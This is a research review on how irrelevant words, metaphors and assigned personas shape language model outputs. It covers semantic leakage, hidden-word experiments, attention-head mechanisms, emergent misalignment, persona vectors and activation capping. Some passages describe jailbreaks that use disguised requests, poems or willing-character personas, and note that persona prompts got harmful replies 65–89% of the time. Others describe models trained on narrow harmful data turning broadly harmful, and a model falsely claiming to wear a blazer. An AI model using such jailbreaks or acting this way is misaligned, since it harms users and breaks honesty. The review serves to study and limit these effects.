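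Irrelevant words in the prompt also affected answers in Chinese and Hebrew, and in longer texts. GPT-4o gave a story about a child named Coral a seaside setting, and it suggested blueberry pancakes to a user who wanted to cook with a blue pan.

### When a detail should matter

The human judges decided whether an answer was related to the concept, not whether the relation was undue. Gonen and colleagues call the relation undue when it is stronger than one would expect in natural data, which makes it a matter of degree. Suppose one man in 500 drives a school bus, and liking yellow doubles the chance to one in 250. "School bus driver" would still be a poor guess about a man who likes yellow.

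Some of the paper's examples are easier to defend. One model completed a sentence about a music lover's nephew by saying that he stole her vinyl records, and music lovers do own more records than other people. In another model's answer, paella was served after a flamenco concert, which could well have been in Spain. The leak rate counts these answers the same way as the one about eucalyptus leaves.

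The reasonable answer also depends on whether the model is describing a person or continuing a text. A writer who mentions that someone likes yellow usually has a reason, and Gonen and colleagues compare the leaking answers to children's stories. On the mixture account, the prompt may resemble a story or riddle in which the details match. A base model that continues it with a school bus could then be predicting the text well, even though the same answer would be a bad inference about a real man. No answer to these prompts is strictly wrong, so the leak rate measures how the model chooses among valid answers.

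### Details about someone else

A model might leak because it exaggerates what a person's tastes reveal about that person. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested this by giving the taste to somebody else. They put 246 concept prompts into three configurations:

- "He likes koalas. His favorite food is"
- "Henry likes koalas. Henry's favorite food is"
- "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is"

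All nine models that Chen and colleagues tested, which included Gemini 2.5 Flash and small versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral, had leak rates above 50% in the third configuration. Four of them leaked more there than when the two sentences were about the same person. Leakage therefore doesn't require the model to build a profile of one person. The story explanation is still possible, though, because a text that moves straight from Henry's koalas to Michael's food may also have a theme. Chen and colleagues used only short prompts, so they could not test whether the effect persists when the koalas are mentioned several pages earlier.

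They then applied the idea to gender, with 124 stereotyped concepts such as a cosmetics store and a hardware store. Each concept appeared in a direct prompt, where someone engages with it ("Someone shopped at a cosmetics store"), and an indirect one, where it is only nearby ("Someone walked past a cosmetics store"). The models then had to say the person's likely gender. With indirect prompts, concepts associated with women raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all the concepts, the indirect prompts shifted answers towards the stereotype 73% as much as the direct ones did.

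Chen and colleagues also measured how likely four base models were to produce "she" or "he" as the next word. On average, the concept multiplied the odds of the stereotyped pronoun by about 2.2 in direct prompts and 1.9 in indirect ones.

Shopping at a cosmetics store is some evidence that a person is a woman, so part of the direct effect could be a reasonable inference. Walking past one is almost no evidence, so the similar size of the two effects is more troubling. However, a few of the indirect prompts give stronger evidence of gender. One says that the person saw an online advertisement for the store, and advertisers often choose their audience by gender.

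### Words a model must keep out of a text

In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), Holtzman and West tested whether an instruction can stop a word from influencing the answer. They gave a model a secret word, told it not to mention the word or hint at it, and asked for a short story. In a new conversation, they showed the same model two stories written with different secret words and asked which one was written with a given word. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

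The secret word never appeared in the stories, but its theme often did. When the word was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. The table gives the percentage of correct picks under this instruction and under a stronger one to avoid any theme or image associated with the word.

| Writer and guesser | Don't mention or hint | Avoid all associations |
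|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3 | 26.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6 | 47.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5 | 26.0 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9 | 30.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6 | 21.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9 | 8.8 |

A score far below 50% also means that the word influenced the story. Opus hid "patience" by writing about a man who smashes plates and drives too fast, so the guesser chose the other story. Reversing every pick would give the right answer 91% of the time for GPT-5.4. Telling the guesser to look for conspicuous absences worked much less well, bringing the score above 50% for only two of the six models tested this way, Opus (59.5%) and Grok (69.8%).

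Each score comes from about 420 picks but only 15 stories, one for each secret word, so it is less precise than Holtzman and West's significance tests imply. Scores of 42% and 45% from 15 stories are weak evidence for their conclusion that GPT-5.4 and Gemini leak in reverse even under the milder instruction. The scores near 80% are stronger evidence of leaking. When the secret words were 15 randomly chosen nouns instead, the four models at the top of the table still scored between 60% and 70%.

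The instruction to keep the secret does not seem to cause the leakage. When the prompt only said "Your word is" followed by the word, four of the five models tested scored between 97% and 100%, partly because they could take this as an invitation to write about the word. The instruction not to hint lowered those scores considerably but made no difference to Opus, which scored 78% either way.

The influence also depends on how many choices the text leaves open. Short jokes scored between 46% and 55%, because models fell back on stock jokes. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 words.

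### Repetition and model size

Similarity scores can't distinguish an association from repetition. If a prompt says a house is green and the model continues with "She saw a green house", the answer scores as similar to "green" even though it only refers back to the house. Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, found that this distorts comparisons between small and large models.

Smilga tested four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on Gonen and colleagues' prompts and on 720 new ones about colours. On prompts that mention one colour and ask for another, the 3-billion-parameter model had a BERTScore leak rate of 84%, compared with 58% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Smilga attributes the smaller model's high scores mostly to repetition. For example, when the prompt described a cake with "tangerine orange" icing, the model made the candles tangerine orange too.

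The smallest models had the opposite problem of ignoring context. The 0.5-billion-parameter model continued with a tree in the yard whether the house was black, green, brown or orange. A model that ignores its context completely gets the ideal leak rate of 50% without distinguishing relevant words from irrelevant ones. Leak rates also depend on how similarity is measured. On Gonen and colleagues' prompts, the 3-billion-parameter model had the highest leak rate of the four models according to BERTScore (83%) and the lowest according to SentenceBERT (74%).

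Other measures distinguish repeating a word from picking up its theme. Holtzman and West's stories never contain the secret word, yet leakage rose sharply with model size. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no leakage that the guesser could detect, while the 70-billion model scored 84%. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured how much an opinion in the prompt raised the probability of different replies. In 20 models from four families, larger models were less likely to repeat the opinion but more likely to produce other opinion statements, including some that did not answer the question. Larger models therefore probably repeat stray words less and pick up their themes more, which a single leak rate cannot show. However, the tendency to repeat a false factual statement rose slightly with size.

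### What causes it inside the model

The best evidence about why irrelevant words show up in answers comes from *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which found that models give extra probability to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, an effect it calls contextual entrainment. Even a random word such as "Promotion", placed before a question about the colour of mangoes, becomes a more likely answer. The probability of such a word typically rises by a factor of 10 to 100, but it starts so low that the model usually still answers correctly.

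Niu and colleagues traced the effect to attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. In Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), they found 36 heads out of 1,024 whose removal reduces the effect for questions about capital cities. When the prompt mentioned a distracting city, that city ranked about 38th on average among the model's candidates for the next token. Setting the output of the 36 heads to zero lowered it to about 1,290th, compared with 1,757th when the prompt did not mention the city. The correct capital still ranked first, and the model's other abilities declined only slightly.

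Niu and colleagues' search found different heads for different kinds of fact, so they concluded that the heads are specific to each kind. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, dispute this. They searched across 19 kinds of relation at once and found 80 heads that worked about as well on each kind as heads found for that kind alone. Of these, 75 also turned up in at least one of the separate searches. Switching off the 80 heads more than cancelled the distraction, improving the correct answer's lead over the distractor by about 1.5 times what the distractor had taken away. Switching off random heads did not help. Liu and Chu also found shared heads. Switching off 2% to 4% of all heads roughly halved the extra probability of repeating a sentence, while switching off the same number at random had almost no effect.

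These interventions show that particular heads cause much of the repetition, at least in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The interventions don't explain the school bus example, because "school bus driver" does not repeat "yellow". None of the three studies measured the leak rate after switching the heads off.

For themes, the evidence from inside models is only correlational. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, trained simple classifiers to detect a concept in a model's activations. When a prompt told Llama 3.1 to avoid a concept, the classifiers detected it more strongly than when the prompt never mentioned it, and the model's text was closer in meaning to the concept. This is partly expected because the prompt names the concept, and the signal was strongest at those words. But a weaker signal also appeared at the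 last token of the prompt, and in prompts that described the concept without naming it. Ramnauth and Scassellati did not alter the activations, so they could not show that the signal caused the change in the text.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, measured how each attention head in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 affected the probability of a forbidden word. Most heads had almost no effect, but a few raised or lowered the word's raw score by up to 4, enough to multiply or divide its odds by about 55. These measurements again cover the word itself, not its theme.

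Holtzman and West propose that a model has to attend to a word to avoid it, which lets the word influence the text. Their evidence is an experiment in which the prompt told the writer to focus on a decoy word instead; they did not look inside any model. With Llama 4, the guesser's score for the real secret fell to 51%, while the decoy was detectable 71% of the time. When a guesser had to name the word, it named the secret in 12 of 75 trials and the decoy in 9, but never both in the same trial. This lack of overlap is only weak support, because it would happen about one time in five even if the two were unrelated.

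## Metaphor and analogy

A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another. Linguists call the thing described the target domain and the area that supplies the vocabulary the source domain. *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models* (Shen, de Sousa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of James Clerk Maxwell, who used fluids and mechanical systems (the source) to reason about electromagnetism (the target).

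Someone who draws an analogy matches things in the source with things in the target and assumes that they are related in the same way. If crime is called a virus, crime corresponds to the infection, residents to the people who can catch it, and poverty or poor schooling to the conditions in which it spreads. Someone who knows that health officials stop epidemics by changing such conditions may conclude that a city should fight crime by reducing poverty. That conclusion depends on the matching as well as the word "virus", whereas in semantic leakage a word affects the answer without any such matching.

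### Crime as a beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With*, the psychologists Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) tested whether such comparisons change what people recommend. They first asked 28 people how to deal with a literal virus infecting a city or a literal wild beast preying on one. Those who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and prevent its spread, for example with a vaccine or a hygiene campaign. Those who imagined the beast wanted to capture it, then kill or cage it. For crime, the first approach corresponds to social reform and the second to catching and jailing criminals.

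They then gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. In one version, crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city and was "lurking in" every neighbourhood. In the other, it was "a virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood. Both versions gave the same crime statistics. The students wrote down what Addison should do, and two people who didn't know which version each student had read sorted the proposals into enforcement and reform. Enforcement made up 74% of the proposals in the beast group and 56% in the virus group. Most students said the statistics had influenced them most, and only 3% named the metaphor.

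Four online experiments varied the design. The table gives the percentage of responses that favoured enforcement.

| Version | Beast | Virus |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphor in several phrases | 74 | 56 |
| Metaphor in one word of the first sentence | 71 | 54 |
| Word shown in a separate task, no metaphor in the report | 64 | 65 |
| One word in the first sentence, choice of issue to investigate | 40 | 22 |
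| One word in the last sentence, choice of issue to investigate | 31 | 36 |

In the separate task, people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read that crime was "ravaging" Addison. The word alone made no difference, so the effect in people does not seem to come from simple association. The metaphor also had no effect when it came at the end of the report. Thibodeau and Boroditsky infer that a metaphor works by shaping how people interpret what they read next. Based on their counts, the difference between the early and late versions is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.02), although each experiment had fewer than 200 participants.

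### The failed replication and the reply

In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) reported that the effect persisted when people chose from a list of solutions instead of writing their own. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) repeated this experiment with two changes. Some participants read a report that began "Crime is a problem", and half of the reports left out other phrases that fit both metaphors, such as "defense systems have weakened". Participants ranked five measures: more street patrols, longer prison sentences, better education, more jobs and welfare, and neighbourhood watch programmes.

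They found no effect of the metaphor in any of their four experiments, one in Dutch and three in English. In the largest, with 1,026 people, enforcement was the first choice of 53% of the beast group, 55% of the virus group and 56% of the "problem" group. Two of the experiments also collected opinions beforehand, and in these, reading the report made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they read.

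In their reply, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), Thibodeau and Boroditsky objected to counting one option, neighbourhood watch, as enforcement, as both teams had done. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), 35 people had earlier rated it 59 on average, but 242 people in 2014 rated it 37. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as reform, the data from the largest of the four experiments showed the effect. They reported that two new experiments, each with more than 500 people, replicated their original result.

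Changing the classification after a failed replication would normally be a reason for doubt, but the new ratings support the change. One of the new experiments is better evidence because it offered only street patrols and education reform, so its result could not depend on neighbourhood watch. The effect on people's choices is probably real but small. Thibodeau and Boroditsky estimate that its size in their earlier five-option experiments was 0.15 to 0.17 on Cohen's w, where 0.1 is conventionally small and 0.3 medium.

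They also dispute that "Crime is a problem" is a neutral version of the metaphors. It differs from them in vividness and emotional force as well as in being literal. The same problem arises in any study, of people or models, that compares a metaphor with a literal paraphrase.

### Metaphors in a model's prompt

There is much less evidence on language models. Hu, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models*, include a diagram in which "beast" leads a model to recommend jails and "virus" leads it to recommend jobs and schools. The diagram is only an illustration, and they don't report how often either word led to either kind of advice.

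They ran one small test of metaphors in a prompt. They trained Qwen3-32B to give harmful advice, then tried to correct it by putting examples of good medical advice in the prompt. One example compared fitness to "a journey, not a two-week sprint". When they replaced this kind of metaphor with one about something more dangerous ("a voyage across the Pacific, not a two-week harbor cruise"), the share of answers at the worst level of harm rose from 20% to 40%. Another example called pain the body's "warning system". When they made this kind of metaphor more concrete ("dashboard check engine light"), the share fell from 40% to 20%.

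Hu and colleagues used only questions on which the model otherwise gave the most harmful kind of answer, and they did not report how many there were. If there were ten, each change would amount to two answers. They also did not try rewording the examples while keeping the metaphor the same, so any rewording might have had a similar effect. At best, this is weak evidence that a metaphor in a prompt can change what a model recommends.

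Hu and colleagues also cite research on getting past a model's safety training. Yan and colleagues disguised forbidden requests as harmless topics, such as a complex cooking recipe, and Bisconti and colleagues wrote harmful requests as poems. Both methods led models to answer requests they would normally refuse. But because a disguise hides what the user is asking for, these attacks don't show that a metaphor changes a model's judgement about a subject it has recognised.

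Models can usually interpret metaphors. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, gave seven open-weight models pairs of sentences and asked whether one followed from the other. They compared metaphorical sentences, such as those using "devour" for eager reading, with literal paraphrases. When the prompt explained the task step by step, every model was more accurate on average with the metaphors, by 1 to 6 percentage points. This does not show that metaphors help, because most of the original pairs shared many words, which made the relation between them easier to detect, and the paraphrases removed much of that overlap. A language model also wrote the paraphrases, and some may have changed the meaning while the answer key stayed the same. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that word overlap and sentence length affected accuracy more than metaphor did.

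*The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026) shows that several models also represent whether language is metaphorical. Metaphorical and literal sentences produced activations that differed in a consistent direction, and shifting the activations in that direction changed the models' output. The sentences were short and in English. The paper does not show that a metaphor for crime changes the policy a model recommends.

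The Addison experiment would be easy to run on a model, but the result would be hard to interpret because the model may have learned about the published experiment, as with the disease problem that Bose used. A good test would need new topics and new metaphors.

The control with a separate word task matters even more for models than it did for people, because the word "beast" alone could make a model suggest cages through semantic leakage. To show that the analogy itself affects the answer, an experimenter would have to find that "Crime is a beast" has more effect than an unrelated sentence about a beast in the same prompt.

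### Analogies as worked examples

An analogy can also help solve a problem, if a method that works on one problem carries over to another. *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners* (Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced analogical prompting, a technique based on this idea. The prompt states a problem and tells the model to recall three to five related problems, write out their solutions, and then solve the original, all in a single reply.

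In one problem, an airline crew of six receives three steak meals and three fish meals at random, and the task is to find the probability that both pilots get fish. GPT-3.5 first wrote and solved three problems about drawing coloured balls or marbles from a bag. The meals correspond to the balls, the fish meals to the balls of one colour, and the two pilots to two draws. In both cases, drawing an item of the chosen kind leaves one fewer of that kind and one fewer overall, so the probability that both pilots get fish is 3/6 × 2/5 = 1/5.

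Yasunaga and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, programming and logic problems with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. It improved accuracy by an average of 4% over older methods, which either told the model to think step by step or supplied the same worked examples for every problem. For programming, they also had the model first write a short tutorial on the main concepts. Without the tutorial, the model sometimes followed the details of its examples too closely.

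These gains don't show that the analogy itself helps. Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant or Random*, tested this by changing the instruction so that the model wrote unrelated examples instead. The table gives GPT-3.5's accuracy in per cent on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and five reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, such as logical deduction and word sorting.

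| Examples the model had to write | GSM8K | MATH | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related problems | 71.5 | 33.3 | 63.2 |
| Problems "not applicable" to the question | 75.5 | 36.1 | 61.9 |
| Random problems of the same type | 75.1 | 36.3 | 60.4 |
| Random problems of other types | 76.3 | 34.1 | 56.4 |
| Biology questions | 75.3 | 34.6 | 61.7 |

The related problems gave the worst results on mathematics, where even explaining photosynthesis first worked better, but they had the best average on the reasoning tasks. Each mathematics figure comes from three samples of 500 problems, so the 4-point gap on GSM8K is probably real, but the gaps of 1 to 3 points on MATH are less certain.

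Qin and colleagues found a likely reason. A problem related to a hard problem tends to be hard too, so the model often gets it wrong. They checked 50 of the examples written for MATH in each of three conditions. The solutions were correct for 62% of the related problems, 72% of the "not applicable" ones and 86% of the random mathematics problems.

They then moved the examples from the model's reply into the prompt so that they could replace the examples' answers with GPT-4's. This raised accuracy on MATH from 37.0% to 44.4% with related problems, but only from 39.8% to 41.2% with inapplicable ones and from 39.2% to 40.0% with random ones. Related examples may therefore be the most useful after all when their answers are right, although a lead of about 3 points could be chance.

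Qin and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of the examples matters most. However, replacing the examples' answers with random numbers lowered the model's accuracy by only 1 to 4 points. GPT-4's more accurate answers may also have explained the methods better. Qin and colleagues recommend having the model write a few problems once, checking the solutions by hand, and using the same set for every question. This was more accurate than writing new examples each time and took less computation.

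These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, which often reasoned in steps only when prompted to. Many newer models do this without being prompted, so the gains may not carry over to them. Shen and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, but measured how varied the models' analogies were, not whether the analogies led to correct answers.

Researchers asked each model for ten creative and diverse analogies for each of a large set of sentences and stories. GPT-4o mini then grouped the analogies by the domain each one drew on, and a human check of a tenth of the data agreed with its grouping in 95% of cases. The ten analogies fell into about two groups on average, and even Grok 4.5, the most varied of the commercial models, averaged 3.5. For a sentence that began "Don't judge a person", models repeatedly used a few comparisons, such as a book or a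 quiet river. Prompts that asked for diversity produced more varied analogies than a plain request did, but an LLM judge tended to rate them lower.

This tendency toward common answers could limit analogical prompting. Yasunaga and colleagues had to tell models to recall distinct problems, because some otherwise wrote the same problem several times.

### Metaphors in training data

Hu and colleagues were mainly interested in metaphors in the text a model learns from, not in its prompt. They wanted to explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model on harmful content in one narrow area makes it behave harmfully in others. In the best-known example, which they attribute to Betley and colleagues (2025), a model trained to write insecure code also gave harmful replies in conversations that had nothing to do with code. (Another explanation is that such training activates a harmful persona.)

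Hu and colleagues propose that metaphors help harmful behaviour spread because they connect one domain to another. "Bypass", for example, literally means to go around a physical obstacle. If harmful medical advice uses the word figuratively to mean getting around a safeguard, the model may learn something about evading controls that also applies to computer security.

They tested this in two ways on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. In one experiment, they trained it on 42,700 poems, which are rich in metaphor, and then on harmful medical advice. They compared it with a model that had only the medical training. In the other experiment, they trained the model only on the medical data, with 49,772 metaphors masked (replaced with a blank marker). They compared it with a model trained on the same data with an equal number of random tokens masked.

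The table gives the percentage of answers that Qwen3-32B, as the judge, placed in the two most harmful of five levels. The questions cover security, law and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The harmful training did not cover security or law. The poetry models went through the medical data 10 times and the masking models 20 times, so the two pairs of columns are not comparable.

| Questions | No poetry | Poetry | Random tokens masked | Metaphors masked |
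|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 24.5 | 53.8 | 47.1 | 28.8 |
| Legal | 23.8 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 19.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 13.5 | 45.0 | 18.3 | 15.7 |

Each test has 300 to 500 questions, so the choice of questions is very unlikely to explain the effects of poetry or the effect of masking on security and legal answers. But Hu and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much these figures would vary if they trained the model again.

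The effects of masking were much smaller in models with 8 billion parameters, between 1.8 and 4.8 points in four comparisons. All four favoured masking the metaphors, but each effect is small enough to be due to chance. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are more sensitive to metaphor. In their only comparison within one model family, the effect was 8.7 points for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 2.6 for the 8-billion one, and the difference between the two effects could also be due to chance.

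### Are the metaphors responsible?

The poetry experiment does not isolate the effect of metaphor. The comparison model had no extra training, and further training even on ordinary text might weaken a model's earlier safety training. Poems also differ from other text in vocabulary, line breaks and subject matter. Training another model on the same amount of prose would have shown how much of the effect is specific to poetry.

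Hu and colleagues ran a partial check on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. After harmful legal training, 7.0% of its answers to security questions were harmful without poetry, 12.9% with poems whose metaphors had been masked, and 16.4% with the full poems. For medical questions, the figures were 24.4%, 28.5% and 33.8%. The masked poems thus produced 63% of the full poems' effect on security questions and 44% on medical questions. Metaphors that the masking missed may explain some of this remaining effect. But Hu and colleagues did not test poems with random words masked, so masking may have reduced the effect simply by removing words, whether or not they were metaphors.

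The experiment that masked medical data did include that control, which makes it the better experiment. However, Hu and colleagues define metaphor broadly enough to include "valuable" in "valuable work" and "overwhelming" in a description of an illness. Such words carry much of a sentence's meaning, whereas random masks often fall on words like "the" and "of". Masking the metaphors may therefore have removed more of the harmful advice itself. A fairer control would mask literal words that matter as much to the meaning.

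Qwen3-32B, which Hu and colleagues used to find the metaphors, also made many mistakes. On a standard test, only 49% of the words it marked were metaphors, and it missed 55% of the real ones. Hu and colleagues argue that missed metaphors would make the measured effect too small. That is reasonable, but if the error rate was similar on the medical data, about half of what they masked was not metaphor.

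Anything that slows a model's learning from harmful data would also make it look less harmful. In a separate check on the harmful medical data, the share of harmful security answers rose from 2.3% after one pass to 24.5% after 10 passes and 47.1% after 20. The 20-pass figure is identical to the one with random tokens masked. If the check used unmasked data, as its description suggests, masking random tokens made no difference, perhaps because those tokens contributed little to the advice.

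Hu and colleagues have some evidence against slower learning. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features people can interpret. With metaphors masked, features linked to harm across domains increased less than with random masking, while features linked only to medical harm increased about as much or more. Testing the models on medical questions would have shown more directly whether both had learned the harmful advice equally well.

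Using Qwen3-32B as the judge is less of a problem, because people also graded 100 of the models' reasoning traces from each masking condition. They placed 66 in the worst two levels with random masking and 37 with metaphor masking, while the LLM judge placed 54 and 42 there. The gap between the conditions was larger in the human grades, so the judge did not create it. Hu and colleagues do not say whether the human graders knew which model had written each trace.

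Hu and colleagues also masked metaphors in examples of good advice, then used those examples to retrain a harmful model. With 10 examples, the share of answers at the worst level of harm was 24.5% after masking metaphors and 16.5% after masking random tokens. With 100 examples, the shares were 10.5% and 9.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. They interpret these results as evidence that metaphors also help good behaviour spread. But removing important words would weaken good advice just as it weakens bad advice, whether or not they are metaphors.

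## Personas assigned in the prompt

Guides to prompting often advise users to begin with a role, such as "You are an expert AI tax analyst". A role specifies who is speaking, while slang or formal wording only hints at it. On the mixture account, the role gives more weight to sources that resemble a tax analyst. An assistant has also learned to follow instructions, so it may play the part even if tax analysts wrote little of its training text. In both cases the role changes the persona, the character the model speaks as, but not the network or what it has learned.

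### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), an essay on Anthropic's alignment blog, Marks, Lindsey and Olah apply this idea to the assistant itself. They propose that a language model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text, including real people, fictional people and fictional AI systems. Post-training then refines one of them, which they call the Assistant, and users mostly interact with it. They credit the idea to earlier writers and aim to name it and collect the evidence.

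The model predicts that rewarding a certain reply to a certain prompt will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would reply that way. This would explain emergent misalignment, where training a language model to write insecure code makes it harmful elsewhere, since someone who slips insecure code into a program is probably careless or malicious in other ways. It also fits a remedy called inoculation prompting. If the user's messages in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code, training on the same code no longer makes the language model harmful elsewhere, because writing it no longer suggests malice. However, the language model may simply have learned to write insecure code when someone asks for it.

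Some of the behavioural evidence is that assistants describe themselves as human. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained why people crave sugar by referring to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model that ran a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Post-training is unlikely to have rewarded this claim, so it probably came from human characters in the training text. The sugar example is weaker evidence, because articles on the subject normally say "our ancestors", and a model could repeat the phrase without simulating anyone.

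The evidence from inside models is stronger. Researchers have found features in a model's activations that respond to sycophantic or sarcastic people in ordinary text. When they increase one of these features, the assistant becomes sycophantic or sarcastic too. In these cases, post-training reused existing features instead of building separate ones for the assistant. Marks and colleagues caution that reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make reuse look more common than it is. Post-training does add some new features, many of them related to refusals and other assistant-specific behaviour.

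### Objections to the model

Assistants also make mistakes that people rarely make. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and then that it was correct. Marks and colleagues compare such cases to a novelist who wrongly believes that water boils at 50°C and so writes characters who believe it too. The comparison is reasonable, but it makes the persona selection model hard to refute, because human-like behaviour supports the model and other behaviour can be explained as a failed attempt to simulate a human-like character.

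A more basic objection is that the character may not explain everything the system does. Marks and colleagues discuss several alternatives:

- The network has goals of its own and only plays the Assistant (the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster).
- Post-training adds a simple mechanism that switches between characters to serve some purpose, such as keeping users engaged, even if none of the characters has that purpose (the "router" view).
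- Another human-like character plays the Assistant and may distort the part (the "actor" view).

At the opposite extreme, the "operating system" view holds that the network only runs the simulation and has no goals.

One experiment counts against the strictest form of the operating system view, in which an assistant is still purely a predictor of text. In the prompt, a user assigned a task to each side of a coin, and the message broke off just before the result of the flip. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the message with the side assigned to a harmless probability problem 88% of the time, and with the side assigned to a plan for poisoning a city's water 1% of the time. Its base model typically gave the two sides about equal probability. The assistant's preferences thus affected text written in the user's voice. Marks and colleagues say this could mean that the network has acquired preferences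 of its own, or that the Assistant's traits leak into everything it writes.

They are unsure how complete their model is, and think it could become less accurate as developers do more post-training. The comparison with a novelist suggests that a language model can play an assigned persona who knows less than it does, but not one who knows more, just as an author can't write a character who knows more than the author.

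### Characters as directions in the activations

We can treat a network's activations at any point as a position in a space with many dimensions. To find the direction for a trait such as sycophancy, researchers prompt the model to show the trait and then to avoid it, average the activations over each set of replies, and subtract:

v = average(h | with the trait) − average(h | without it)

Here h is the activations and v is the resulting direction. Suppose there were only two activations, and their averages were (5, 2) with the trait and (1, 2) without it. The difference is (4, 0), so the trait corresponds to the first activation. Anything the two sets share, such as the topic of the questions, cancels out.

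Adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes should strengthen the trait, and subtracting one should weaken it. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes tests of this on two open-weight models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Adding the "evil" vector made the models write about unethical acts, and adding the sycophancy vector made them flatter the user. The vectors were also useful for measurement. When system prompts encouraged a trait to varying degrees, the activations before the reply predicted how strongly the reply would show it.

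When Anthropic subtracted an unwanted trait's vector from models that had acquired the trait in training, the trait weakened but the models' general abilities declined. Adding the vector during training worked better. It reduced the pressure on the model to change in that direction, which limited the trait with little or no loss on MMLU.

### What moves a model away from its default character

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of subtraction to compare a model's default character with many others. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and combined them with 240 questions to prompt Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters), Qwen 3 (32 billion) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion). An LLM judge sorted the replies by how fully each one played its role, and the researchers averaged the activations for each role.

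In all three models, the roles differed most along a direction that ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards and tricksters, to professional ones, such as consultants and analysts. The default assistant was close to the professional end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's average activation minus the average activation over the roles that the models fully played.

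Moving the activations away from the assistant end made the models identify with their roles more completely. When a prompt told Qwen it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. After the change, it said it was born in São Paulo. Lu and colleagues also moved the activations of two base models towards the assistant end, which made the models describe themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people, as the persona selection model would predict.

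They then simulated conversations with no assigned role, in which another language model played the user. Requests for help with code or writing kept the models near their default character. Conversations that resembled therapy, or that concerned whether AI systems are conscious, moved them well away from it. Four kinds of message had the largest effect:

- pressing the model to reflect on its own workings
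- asking what its experience is like
- requesting a piece of writing in a particular voice
- disclosing emotional distress.

Lu and colleagues call this movement persona drift, but the model's position on the axis depended mostly on what the user had just written. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. The conversations therefore moved away from the default partly because the users' messages changed. The analysis did not separate a message's subject from its tone, so it cannot show whether an emotional style would have the same effect with an ordinary request.

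Leaving the default assistant character made harmful replies more likely, but the choice of new character also mattered. Demons gave more harmful replies than angels, although both were about equally far from the assistant. Prompts designed to get past safety training by assigning a willing character drew harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time, compared with at most 4.5% for the same questions without a character.

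To limit the movement, Lu and colleagues put a floor under the model's position on the axis, a method they call activation capping:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

In this formula, v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of the activations along it and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 3. If the activations are at position 1, the formula adds 2v to move them to 3, and if they are at 5, it leaves them unchanged. Capping reduced harmful replies to the persona prompts by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering their scores on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the best setting using the same tests, so capping may work somewhat less well on new prompts. None of the three models was among the most capable at the time, and none reasoned at length before answering.

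The axis also suggests why expert roles might make little difference. Lu and colleagues found that models usually took on roles such as researcher or lawyer while still identifying as an AI. If the default assistant already resembles a consultant or an analyst, telling it to be one is a small change. They did not measure the models' accuracy in each role, but several other studies did.

### Expert and low-knowledge personas

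Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested six models from OpenAI and Google for the Wharton School report *Playing Pretend*. They used the science questions of GPQA Diamond and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The personas included "world-class" experts in eight fields, a layperson, a young child and a toddler "who thinks the moon is made of cheese". Each model answered each question 25 times under each persona.

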